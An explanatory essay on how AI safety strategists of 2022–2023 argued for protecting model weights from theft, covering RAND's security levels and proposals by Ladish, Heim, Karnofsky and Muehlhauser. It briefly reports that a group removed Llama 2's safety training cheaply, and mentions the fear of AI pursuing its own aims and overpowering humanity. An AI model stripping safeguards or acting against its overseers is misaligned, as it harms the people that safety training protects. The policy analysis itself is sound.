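# Information security among AI safety strategists' requests to AI companies and governments, 2022–2023

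## Model weights, information security and what counts as an ask

In 2022 and 2023, a small group of AI safety strategists published proposals for reducing the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. They worked at charities, think tanks, universities and AI companies, and their job was to figure out which actions would reduce that risk. Much of their work consisted of asks, meaning concrete things they wanted a company or government to do, such as testing a model before releasing it or tracking who buys advanced chips. Many of their lists included information security, which is the protection of data, code and systems against theft, spying and tampering. It covers guarded server rooms and staff background checks as well as encryption. When the strategists wrote about security, their main concern was usually protecting a model's weights.

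### What a thief gets

A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT is mostly a very long list of numbers. At the start of training the numbers are random and the model produces gibberish. Computers then process an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly adjusting the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The final numbers are called the weights. They are stored in ordinary files, which take up terabytes for the largest models, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without its developer.

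Running a model costs very little compared with training it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments; a thousand make about 750 words). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 11 trillion words of output. Anyone who steals the weights also benefits from the data the developer gathered and the improvements its researchers made. To use the weights, a thief needs only computers to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND's researchers thought an attacker might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

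Someone who steals a model's weights gets most of what the developer paid for in training, but not everything the developer knows. Building the next, better model takes know-how that, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, is scattered through code, documents and people's heads, and some of which can be passed on in a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard because the files are so large that an unexpected transfer stands out, and because most people who use a model at work never need to read the files.

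Theft also strips away the developer's safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, help with weapons for example, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals out again. Jeffrey Ladish, a security specialist who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, described doing this in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. His group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. And nobody can call a copy back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked for good, and pointed to a Meta model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. (If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes them "open weights", guarding any particular copy is pointless.)

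### Criminals and states

How hard it is to protect the weights depends on who wants them. Most criminals who attack companies want money and don't care which company they attack. They send the same fraudulent email to thousands of firms, or scan the internet for machines with out-of-date software. A company can stop most of these attacks by updating its software, requiring a second proof of identity at login and teaching staff to recognise fraudulent messages. Some criminals are more capable. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group apparently made up largely of teenagers, broke into the chipmaker Nvidia and took source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. According to Ladish, they got in by social engineering (deceiving people into handing over access) and needed no advanced hacking tools.

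A nation-state attacker is a government's hacking or spying service. It has far more money and staff than ordinary criminals, chooses its targets for a reason, and can keep trying for years. According to figures gathered by RAND, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Such a service can look for software flaws that the software's own maker has not found, bribe or blackmail an employee, get its own candidate hired, or tamper with equipment before delivery. Security staff often judge a defence by what it would cost to break, but this is misleading when the attacker is a state, which can reuse tools it has already built and so spends little on one more attack. Governments themselves lose to such attackers. Ladish gave the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs Chinese hackers obtained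 by breaking into some of the less secure companies on the project and working their way across to the others.

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of getting at model weights and asked experts which attackers could manage each one. Eight were probably out of reach for criminals and other weaker attackers but feasible for operations as capable as those of states. The researchers used this work to derive five levels of security, which Ladish described in plain language. Level 1 is the basic protection that most companies have. Level 2 stops ransomware and mass phishing, and level 3 stops a group like Lapsus$. Level 4 may be enough against a state that ranks the company, say, 400th on its list of targets. Level 5 is needed when a leading state badly wants what the company has.

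The measures at the two ends of this scale have little in common. For level 5, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a purpose-built facility with one-way data links, software that does not change, and little connection to the outside world. "Better information security" can mean that or updating laptops, and a person who endorses the phrase may have only the laptop updates in mind.

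### Who the strategists were

Many AI safety strategists worked at a few organizations. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded much of the field. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Rethink Priorities did research, and GovAI also helped newcomers enter the profession. 80,000 Hours advised people on careers that do good. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, had their own policy and security staff who took part in the same discussions.

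Some of these organisations shared a funder, Open Philanthropy. Its account of its own giving, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, lists GovAI and career advice among the things it funded to build up the field. It later gave GovAI general support, and it also made grants to 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities a $612,185 contract for research on AI governance, which it hoped would inform its own choice of AI policy grants, and later a two-year grant of $2,728,319.

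The people involved also overlapped. In 2019 Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, both on Open Philanthropy's staff, wrote a post encouraging people worried about global catastrophes to consider careers in information security. 80,000 Hours ran the sign-up form, and some staff at both organisations could see the answers. Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked Ladish, along with staff at 80,000 Hours and OpenAI, for comments. Four years later Lennart Heim of GovAI co-wrote *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey of expert opinion. Its named respondents include Muehlhauser, Robert Trager of GovAI, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, and Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who published advice to AI companies in the same period. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, according to a later 80,000 Hours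 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

Small fields tend to have ties like these, with nothing sinister about them, and 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a career guide from 2026, still describes AI security as small and densely interconnected. But five endorsements of information security from these organisations are weaker evidence than five from strangers, because the writers commented on each other's drafts and some of them paid others. The writers also disagreed on some points. Zabel and Muehlhauser reported in 2019 that, as far as they knew, the worry about theft was common among people who had studied advanced AI for several years, but that those people still disagreed a good deal about the details and the relative size of the various risks.

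### Mentioning, listing, rating and ranking

People can share a worry and still disagree about how much it matters, so it helps to look at how an author treats an ask. The weakest treatment is a mention, where the author raises the ask and says something in its favour. Karnofsky did this on the 80,000 Hours podcast when he talked about why information security was important and underrated. Even an enthusiastic mention leaves open what the author would give up to have the ask met.

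Including an ask in a list means that it met some standard for inclusion, which a careful author states. Muehlhauser, for instance, wrote in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023) that he had picked goals he tentatively thought would increase the odds of good outcomes from advanced AI. A list, even a numbered one, is not a ranking unless the author says that the order matters.

Rating an ask means scoring it on a scale, on its own. Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate their agreement with fifty statements about what AI companies should do, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Each statement was rated separately, so a respondent could give all fifty a 2.

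An ask's priority is its rank when it competes with other asks for money, staff or political effort, so one ask can move up only if another moves down. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) placed information security among the highest-impact careers the organization had researched, partly because few suitable people were entering the field and AI labs found the jobs hard to fill. That ranking compares careers and doesn't settle whether a government should work on security before anything else.

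Rating asks and ranking them can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Ten strategists rate three asks. All ten strongly agree that companies should protect model weights from theft. Eight strongly agree that outsiders should test models before release, and the other two somewhat disagree. Seven strongly agree that the largest training runs should need a government licence, and three strongly disagree. Each strategist then ranks the three asks.

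| Ask | In favour | Average rating (-2 to 2) | First places | Average place (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | 10 of 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Outside tests before release | 8 of 10 | 1.4 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Licences for the largest training runs | 7 of 10 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.9 |

Five of the strategists favour both tests and licences and rank security third. The other five favour only one of the two, which they rank first, and put security second, ahead of the ask they oppose. Security therefore has the best rating in the table but the worst rank. If the ten can press only one point with a minister, they will not choose security, though it is the only one of the three asks on which none of them will dissent. Its low rank matters only where the asks compete for the same limited money or attention.

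### The Ladish and Heim essay of May 2022

The period opens with an argument for information security alone. On 2 May 2022, Ladish and Heim (2022) published *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Ladish was then on Anthropic's security team, which he recalled in his 2024 talk was just himself and Ben Mann, both part-time. Heim was at GovAI. Their post followed up on one by Zabel and Muehlhauser. They wrote in a personal capacity and thanked Muehlhauser, Mann and Markus Anderljung of GovAI for feedback.

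Ladish and Heim held that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, could threaten human survival, and that companies and states would compete hard to get it. They therefore expected advanced hackers to target the developers, the suppliers of their chips and software, and even governance researchers who might know something of strategic value. Good security would reduce the danger by making it harder for reckless groups to steal powerful systems and by easing the pressure on careful developers to hurry.

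Ladish and Heim thought the effort would have to be extraordinary because modern AI projects give attackers so many ways in. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the model. The code ran on rented cloud machines, on top of an operating system whose core alone has over 20 million lines. Staff can fall for fraudulent messages. Ladish and Heim expected states to take an interest for military and commercial reasons, and because governments might come to see AGI as a strategic prize. They conceded that a state that does not think AGI matters has less reason to spy on the people building it.

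Ladish and Heim's evidence supports the modest version of the ask better than the ambitious one. Of the three recent breaches they described at length, only one involved state-grade tools, the Pegasus spyware that governments bought to take over iPhones without any action by the owner. The other two were the 2020 takeover of prominent Twitter accounts and the Lapsus$ attack on Nvidia. Both were probably the work of teenagers, and Ladish and Heim noted that good security practice could have mitigated them or made them much more expensive. The case for defending against states rests more on the general record of espionage, such as the Chinese hacking of more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013.

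Ladish and Heim wanted the movement to "prioritize" information security, but they did not compare it with other uses of the same people's time or money. In the terms above, this is a long and forceful mention. They recommended adopting the cheap measures immediately (current software, encryption, strong login checks) and warned that background checks, staff training and sturdier systems would bring difficult tradeoffs. They otherwise deliberately avoided specifics, and asked for awareness of the threat and investment in secure infrastructure.

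Readers were mostly sympathetic, and their doubts were about how much security could achieve. One thought that labs could keep out most attackers but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from taking at least the source code, so treaties or mutual deterrence would also be needed. The same reader pointed out that spying sometimes helps, because a country that learns its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners on safety. On the website LessWrong, where Ladish and Heim also posted the essay, another reader agreed that dangerous systems should not leak but objected that very little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. The reply on the forum was that whether a determined state could be kept out remained an open question, worth treating as an untested hypothesis because many plans for making AGI safe would fail if nobody could secure its development.

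## Security in the advice to AI companies

Ladish and Heim argued for security on its own, but AI companies more often met this request in longer lists that also called for safety research, outside testing and restraint in publishing. Holden Karnofsky gave the most developed advice of this kind in a series of essays in 2022 and 2023. He worried that AI able to automate scientific research could arrive within decades, pursue its own aims and overpower humanity. He thought this likely enough that companies should prepare, and from the start he included securing their models in that preparation.

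### Magma and the minefield

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky imagined a leading AI developer, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. He used the term to mean roughly AI that can do everything people do to advance science and technology. Magma thinks it has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. Its systems may have dangerous aims if it deploys them too soon, but a less careful developer may deploy first if it waits.

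His next essay about Magma set out four goals for the period before the company can trust its own systems: alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend), security, deals with other companies, and producing public goods. Security was part of a wider policy on who should know what. Magma might want to spread knowledge of where dangerous aims and security holes come from, because careless developers could use it to fix their own systems. But it would want to protect the model's weights, which a careless developer could deploy with little further work.

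On 22 December, Karnofsky (2022) presented the problem to a wider audience in *Racing through a minefield*. Each player wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine, and a single mine can endanger everyone. He hoped that cautious actors, meaning companies and governments that take the danger of misaligned AI very seriously, would together stay strong enough to contain the incautious ones. He listed six things they could do: alignment research, threat assessment (finding out and showing how dangerous AI is), avoiding races, selective information sharing, global monitoring, and deploying safe AI to protect against other people's dangerous AI.

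The advice treated security as the strictest case of information sharing. Under this advice, cautious actors should spread safety techniques widely, share demonstrations of dangerous abilities with some people, and share with nobody the files that would let a hacker run the model. Karnofsky doubted that the market would provide this level of security. He wrote that a commercial project usually needs reasonable protection against hackers but doesn't necessarily need to withstand a state determined to steal from it.

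Karnofsky's *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, published on his blog Cold Takes on 10 February 2023, gave security its own heading. It named four ways to reduce the risks: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and strong security. Karnofsky was concerned that someone might steal major components of an AI system and deploy it incautiously. He listed security last in this essay and second when he repeated the four ten days later, so the order doesn't show how he ranked it.

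### The ask of February 2023

On 20 February Karnofsky published *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*. He started with three basics: alignment research, strong security, and safety standards. He didn't need to list careful AI projects, since he was now writing to the companies that would run them.

He asked companies to prioritize "strong security, beyond what normal commercial incentives would call for". He thought it could easily take years to build systems, processes and technologies secure enough for very high-stakes AI, which is a reason to start long before a company has anything that dangerous. He also thought companies might need two kinds of security staff, some to handle everyday needs and others to experiment with "more exotic setups" that could become necessary as the incentive to steal AI grows. He didn't describe these setups, but a purpose-built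 data centre of the sort RAND later proposed for its level 5 would presumably count.

Later in the essay, Karnofsky asked companies to discuss high-stakes situations in advance, including when extremely costly security measures would become worth using. He did not answer that question, so companies could tell that he wanted more security but not how much. He also advised them to choose employees and investors carefully, and to reduce the risk that either would leak sensitive information.

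The essay contains roughly ten pieces of advice. Besides the basics, Karnofsky asked companies to avoid hype, succeed commercially, and prepare for hard decisions in five ways, such as adopting a legal structure that lets directors put the public ahead of shareholders. He didn't rank the advice, and he used the word "prioritize" for both alignment research and security. In the previous section's terms, the essay lists security, though prominently.

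Karnofsky insisted that his suggestions were practical. He wrote that he could name more than one AI company that had made a serious effort at each of them, beyond what it would have done for profit alone. He declined to name any because he didn't want to discuss whom he had included or left out. Readers therefore can't check the claim for security, and there is some reason to doubt that the efforts there were large. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team had two part-time members in the spring of 2022.

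He also disclosed a conflict of interest. In a footnote Karnofsky told readers that his wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. A later disclosure of his was fuller: she was Anthropic's co-founder and president. It's hard to say which way this would bias him on security. Advice to keep models locked up suits companies that sell access to them, but advice to spend more on locks than the business requires does not. The conflict bears more on his belief that some developers are careful, since readers would naturally wonder whether he had his wife's employer in mind. (He now works there himself.)

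The essay drew three comments on LessWrong, one of them a reply by Karnofsky. All three were about whether governments should get more involved in AI, and nobody discussed the advice on security.

### The argument from cautious and incautious developers

Karnofsky's reason for the ask comes down to four claims:

1. Developers who take the dangers seriously may be ahead of those who don't.
2. A lead gives them time to do safety work before anyone else can deploy a comparable system.
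3. Someone who steals their model can deploy it without doing that work.
4. Ordinary corporate security won't stop a well-funded state from stealing it.

None of these seems outlandish, but each of them fails in some cases, and the cases are realistic.

The Magma essays assume that the careful company has a lead, which is reasonable for a thought experiment. Suppose the company finishes a model nine months before its nearest careless rival could. If the rival steals the model after one month, the company loses eight months of its lead. If better security delays the theft until six months have passed, it loses three. In general, a theft after *t* months shortens a lead of *L* months by *L* − *t* months, or not at all if *t* is larger than *L*. So security needn't be perfect to be worth having, but on this argument a company with no lead over the thief has nothing to protect.

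A careful company that is behind its competitors still has reason to protect its model, because what matters is its lead over whoever might steal it. In Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, later advice to the same imaginary company, Magma is within a few months of the frontier. It might trail its best rival and still be years ahead of a state with a weak AI industry. That state would steal from whichever of the top companies had the weakest security, so one company's spending on security achieves little if its equals don't spend too. This is a good reason for common standards, which Karnofsky also wanted, but a much weaker reason for a single company to spend on security by itself.

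Good security protects the front-runner's lead even if that company is reckless. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues made a similar argument for publishing less research, and they conceded that it relies on the leading developers being relatively responsible. If they aren't, concentrating power in a few firms could be undesirable. Karnofsky also warned that a developer could easily decide that its own systems are safer than everyone else's and that it should therefore go ahead.

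Even a careful company may waste its lead, because safety work has to compete with the next product and the next, more powerful model. Karnofsky asked companies to discuss beforehand whether they would use AI that can do most of what people do to work on safety or on better algorithms. Good security can give a company more time, but that time is much less useful if the company uses it to get further ahead.

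Theft would still matter if alignment turned out to be easy and developers needed little time for it. Karnofsky expected trouble even if making a system safe takes only about 10 percent more effort than making a dangerous one, because there could be many developers and some of them wouldn't put in the extra 10 percent. A thief who takes a model before its developer has done the safety work may not do that work either. Even a perfectly obedient model is dangerous if the thief wants to do harm with it.

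The argument that theft hands the model to someone careless is weaker when another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because nobody then needs to steal one. In the example above, if a third developer publishes an equal model in the fourth month, preventing a theft in the sixth month makes no difference. Karnofsky was wary of open weights, mainly because he thought that publishing models could add to hype and make safety standards harder to enforce. On LessWrong he called the practice mostly negative, or at best neutral, for the risks he cared about most. On Cold Takes he said only that he didn't tend to think it highly beneficial.

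Thieves also need computing power to run a stolen model. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a set of quick forum posts, Banerjee argued that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allowed for an exception if the model were unreleased and better value than anything on the market. This argument addresses only one motive for theft. A government that wants a model for its hackers or weapons designers doesn't need to undercut OpenAI, and may not need to serve millions of customers. Karnofsky later wrote that a thief would probably also have to rebuild much of the software and working practice around a model to get its full benefit, which could be difficult.

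Of the four claims, the one about states has the best evidence. In his essays for companies, Karnofsky mostly asserted that it is extremely hard to protect data and code against a well-funded spying operation. RAND's report later supplied the detail by listing ways to get at model weights. The report is not fully independent of Karnofsky, since it thanks him, among others, for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. But governments' record of failing to keep their own secrets is evidence that doesn't depend on him.

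Karnofsky thought it was likely feasible to make theft by a state at least difficult and unreliable. He knew people who thought the situation hopeless, in which case extra security might be a waste of money. If an attempt takes months, the delay could make a huge difference, and governments could threaten to retaliate against thieves. That is plausible, but the value of the request for security then depends on how long a lead would last and how many months a given amount of security would add, and nobody knew either in 2023.

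A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting its weights, because it will consider the loss of a product but not the harm to everyone else from the catastrophe Karnofsky feared. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish listed an incentive problem among the reasons security is so difficult. Strict security can also slow down a company's own researchers, reducing the lead it is meant to protect.

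Karnofsky later considered how much each of his four ways of reducing risk could achieve if the other three went badly. Alignment researchers might find a cheap method that works even on AI far more capable than people, and a careful company with a lead of several months might get enormous amounts of safety research out of its own AI. He thought the question hardly applied to security. The one exception he could think of, which he called somewhat far-fetched, was an environment secure enough to hold misaligned AI captive. He still thought a handful of very good security people could make a large difference, and that people worried about AI catastrophe were giving the subject little emphasis.

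### Other lists for AI labs

Some strategists gave security less attention. On 12 November 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published *Ways to buy time* for alignment researchers who might do more good by slowing the arrival of dangerous AI. Two of the seven kinds of work they proposed included security. They said safety and governance teams at the labs should push their employers to maintain strong information security, and labs could set an example with "infosecurity policies". Their example of such a policy was the AI company Conjecture's internal rules on handling hazardous information. Such rules mainly restrain a company's own staff and do little against foreign hackers.

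Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez also said which work they thought most important, which few people who wrote such lists did. They chose talking directly to researchers at the labs, demonstrating alignment failures, and organising events that bring the two camps together. Security is not among these three, or among the three projects they thought could absorb the most people. This is only weak evidence of low priority, because they were advising alignment researchers, few of whom could have secured a data centre. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that about half of the proposals would do harm if done badly. He thought the other half were great, but said the way to accomplish them was to join the labs' safety and governance teams, which were already doing them.

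In their 2023 paper on publishing, Wasil and colleagues recommended that labs have a review board examine risky publications before release, have researchers fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks, and keep sensitive findings in a private, time-stamped archive until someone else publishes the same thing. The board would include security staff as well as people from the technical safety and governance teams. The paper focuses mainly on information that labs deliberately disclose. It leaves rules on sharing information inside a company, and the leaks and thefts they might prevent, to future research.

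Wasil and colleagues wrote that if each employee has a 99.5 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance of a leak is 60 percent when 100 people know it and 92 percent when 500 do. The second figure is right, but the first is the chance that the secret is kept (0.995 to the power of 100 is about 0.61), so the chance of a leak is about 39 percent. Their point that secrets get much harder to keep as more people learn them still holds. Their claim that labs could store findings in private archives with only marginal risks of leaks or espionage is more surprising. Karnofsky thought that protecting data from a serious spying operation was extremely difficult, and if he was right, an archive holding a lab's most sensitive discoveries in one place would be an attractive target.

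*Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks* (2023), a DeepMind paper by Shevlane and colleagues, lists four aims for company policy or regulation: responsible training, responsible deployment, transparency and appropriate security. It calls for strong controls on models that might pose extreme risks. This request is narrower than Karnofsky's, since a company could read it as permission to wait until its tests show that a model is dangerous, whereas Karnofsky wanted companies to start years earlier.

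Zach Stein-Perlman's *Ideas for AI labs* (2023) took the opposite approach and collected a wide range of proposals and reading. First posted on 24 April and updated until July, it sorted them under headings such as coordination, transparency and publication practices. Security gets a single line in the miscellaneous section at the end. Beneath it, Stein-Perlman noted that a private reading list on security existed but didn't have much about what labs, or anyone else, should do.

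| List | Date | Items | Ordered by importance? | Wording on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and colleagues | 12 November 2022 | 7 | Three named as most important, without security | Labs' teams should push them to "maintain strong information security" |
| Karnofsky | 20 February 2023 | About 10, of which 3 are basics | No | "strong security, beyond what normal commercial incentives would call for" |
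| Stein-Perlman | 24 April 2023 | Dozens, unnumbered | No | "Improve your security (operational security, information security, and cybersecurity)" |
| Wasil and colleagues | 2023 | 3 | No | A security team member on the board that reviews publications |
| Shevlane and colleagues | 2023 | 4 | Numbered, with no stated ranking | "Strong information security controls and systems" for models that might pose extreme risks |

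The five rows are not fully independent. Wasil helped write two of the lists. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez borrowed the name Magma for their imaginary lab. Stein-Perlman's reading list links to the other four works in the table and to Karnofsky's earlier essays, so its line on security partly repeats what the others had already proposed.

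## Security in the proposals for US policy

One company's security achieves little if a thief can steal from an equally capable competitor. No company can make its competitors spend more on security, but a government can. In 2023 several strategists and one chief executive included security in their proposals for US policy. Unlike advice to companies, these proposals raised the questions of which developers a rule covers, who checks that they comply, and what happens to those that don't.

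### Karnofsky's doubts about government

In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, published on Cold Takes in February 2023, Karnofsky wrote that he was nervous about most of the ways governments could get involved in AI at the time (he was thinking mainly of the US). He thought people still knew very little about the situations that would matter most, and that governments find it harder than companies to get rid of rules that no longer make sense. He also worried that governments cared too much about building powerful AI before other countries did, and too little about the possibility that it could endanger everyone.

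He made only about eight suggestions, some of them very general, such as building up expertise and not putting terrible people in power. Apart from the general ones, his top suggestion was that governments gather intelligence on how capable other countries' AI is, so that they know if a rival is close to deploying something dangerous and can avoid a panicked race if none is.

Security was the last of four measures that he thought were worth doing and had relatively little downside. The other three were funding alignment research, keeping options open for later regulation, and building relationships with leading AI researchers. He wanted governments to encourage investment in security. His impression was that they are often better than companies at keeping out determined, well-funded thieves, and he thought they could help with "and even enforce" strong security at key AI companies.

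Those last words don't fit easily with the rest of the essay. Encouragement takes few resources and is easy to stop, but enforcement requires a law, an agency and inspectors, the kind of arrangement that made Karnofsky nervous. He may have thought a rule about guarding models was safer than a rule about what models may do, but he didn't say so.

### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

Two months later, on 17 April, Muehlhauser published a list that asked for much more. Most of his twelve ideas would have the US government require, license or restrict something. He wrote that they were in no particular order, so the security requirement's place at number five doesn't indicate its importance.

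He wrote that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them could turn out to do net harm. To his knowledge, nobody had worked them out in enough detail for the government to adopt them immediately, and many experts opposed (or supported) each one. He didn't expect the post to convince anyone and published it because people kept asking him for policy ideas. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares, and said that the opinions were his own, not Anthropic's or Open Philanthropy's.

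Item 5 would require "extra-stringent" protection for frontier models, covering computers, buildings and staff, during training as well as afterwards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 24 people from AI companies, universities and think tanks, says that training can take several months and that developers commonly save copies of a partly trained model to check its progress. A copy from the last weeks of training may be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model, so a rule that began at release would leave the model exposed for months.

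Muehlhauser didn't define "extra-stringent", and he only sketched which models the rule would cover. In item 1 he suggested counting a model as frontier if its developer had trained it with, for example, as much computing power as $1 billion could buy. GPT-4 reportedly cost less than a tenth of that to train. If Congress had used the same threshold for item 5, the rule would probably have covered no existing model. That could still be sensible, since he was worried about models more powerful than GPT-4, but it makes his request much milder for the companies of 2023 than it sounds.

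Four other items bear on the security of models:

- Item 4, a licence for developing frontier models, would give the government more control over their spread.
- Item 8 would fund research on defensive information security. Muehlhauser thought that even very broad funding would help.
- Item 9 would protect companies from antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, when they work together on safety and security.
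- Item 11 would clarify when developers are liable for harm, including harm that results from negligent security.

(Item 2 also mentions security, but it means features built into chips that would let the authorities check how people use them, or even shut them down remotely.)

Item 5 would require companies to spend money on security, the research in item 8 would make that spending more effective, the antitrust exemption in item 9 would let companies share what they know, and the liability in item 11 would make carelessness expensive. Liability seems the least promising of the four, at least against states. Muehlhauser had clear physical or financial harms in mind, and if a foreign government quietly steals a model and keeps it for its own hackers, people in America may never have grounds to sue.

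Protecting a model's weights doesn't stop a paying customer from asking the model a huge number of questions and training a smaller model on the answers. In March 2023 Stanford researchers tried to recreate ChatGPT in roughly this way for less than $600, although, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, later research suggested that the method doesn't match the larger model's abilities. To address this kind of copying, Muehlhauser's item 1 would restrict customers' access to models in some ways, in addition to restricting the export of the models themselves.

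### Why the security requirement leans on a licence

Muehlhauser wrote that the information security requirements would be hard to implement without item 4, the licence. He explained briefly that a licence would give the government a better view of potentially dangerous development.

If Congress passed item 5 by itself, the rule would apply from the start of training, when the developer may not have announced or sold anything. Inspectors can't check the security of a training run they don't know about. They could punish the developer after a theft, but by then it would be too late. A licence would require the developer to come forward before training starts and show that its protection is good enough.

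The licence has a similar weakness, since a developer could train a model on undeclared computers. Muehlhauser therefore wanted the government to track advanced chips and license anyone who brings large numbers of them together (item 3). So the mild request that companies guard their models depends on two much more contentious ones.

Licensing was contentious even among people who favoured regulation. Anderljung and colleagues thought that only the riskiest AI activities warranted it, and that requiring it for the models of the day could burden developers excessively. They also warned that regulation can strengthen the leading companies, and that companies can end up steering their regulators. The public may have been more supportive. Anderljung and colleagues cited an American poll of January 2022 in which 52 percent supported a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance, and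 a later one in which 70 percent did.

Depending on licensing could make a security requirement less likely, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the US has a 20 percent chance of adopting licensing. A serious security requirement has an 80 percent chance of being adopted if it does, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of the requirement is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24 percent. If a simple register of developers would support the requirement just as well and has a 50 percent chance of passing, the overall chance rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45 percent. Anyone who cares mainly about security therefore has reason to find out whether the requirement needs licensing.

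I think it mostly doesn't.

Item 4 combines tracking with permission, and the tracking provides most of the visibility. The US already runs a similar security regime for dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, which Anderljung and colleagues offered as a precedent, most people who hold such materials must register, assess the risk that bad actors could gain access to them, and accept inspections. A register of frontier developers would be short. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, estimated that a threshold set to catch the next generation of models would cover only a handful of companies, each able to spend around $100 million on training.

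Unlike a licence, a register can't stop a developer with poor security from starting to train a model. This is a serious drawback because theft is irreversible. The case for a licence is stronger for the most dangerous models than for those companies were training in 2023.

Some proposals involve neither a register nor a licence. Fist and colleagues proposed making good practice a condition of government contracts, which they described as a possible middle ground between voluntary and mandatory standards. A later RAND report on governing the security of frontier AI includes among its options a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry body that certifies firms, and self-regulation with government help. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Lizka (2023) reposted Muehlhauser's list, one reader thought an informal agreement among the few leading labs would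 achieve much the same as a law. Another wanted a version of the list for the CIA and the National Security Agency, which have more freedom to act than regulators. None of these would bind a developer that wants nothing from the government and ignores its peers.

The case for licensing also depends partly on concerns about security. Anderljung and colleagues argued that licensing the release of a model may not be enough, because someone could steal or leak it before release, and that the government might therefore need to license development as well. A senator who accepts the danger of theft has accepted one of the main arguments for this broader licence, so opponents of licensing have some reason to be wary of requests for better security, even if those requests look harmless.

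### Tyler Cowen's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the twelve ideas and responded to them in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He opposed two outright. He saw security features on chips (item 2) as a proposal for "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers, and expected them to drive a lot of activity underground. He also opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for harm (item 11). He was probably opposed to restricting customers' access to models as well, though he wasn't sure what Muehlhauser meant by it.

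Cowen said he was OK with some of the ideas, "provided they are applied liberally". He gave the example of the iPhone, saying that each new edition needs a regulator's consent and that this hasn't held up progress much. He didn't know whether items 3 to 6 (the two licences, the security requirement and the testing requirement) would work that way, because he couldn't tell how strict a standard Muehlhauser intended or who would decide.

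Cowen never objected to protecting models from theft. He rejected the item that would penalise negligent security, left open the licence and the security requirement, and didn't comment by number on the research funding or the antitrust exemption. His question about item 5 was fair, and Muehlhauser's post doesn't answer it. A regulator can test a phone against published limits, but there was no agreed scale for the protection of model weights. RAND's five levels came a year later. The lower levels would easily pass Cowen's test, but it's hard to see how anyone could apply the highest one liberally.

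Cowen also asked, less fairly, why the list contained so many regulations but left the government's AI subsidies alone, and he joked about banning Canadians, who are known for their AI research, from entering the country. Muehlhauser had addressed subsidies in a footnote, saying he weakly expected funding for chip factories and AI research to do net harm. Cowen's complaint that nobody had modelled the fears behind the list is stronger, and it applies to security too, since nobody could say how many months of delay a given amount of protection would produce.

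Forum readers mostly discussed the list as a whole, and none discussed the security requirement specifically. One thought any regulation was premature because developers weren't training anything close to general intelligence. Stein-Perlman was tentatively excited about all twelve ideas.

### Other proposals of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) five days before Muehlhauser's list appeared. The institute had just organised an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on the riskiest AI experiments. The fifth of the paper's seven recommendations to governments was to prevent and track leaks of AI models. The institute argued that companies may have too little incentive to protect their models and that their defences are often insufficient, citing the March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model as evidence.

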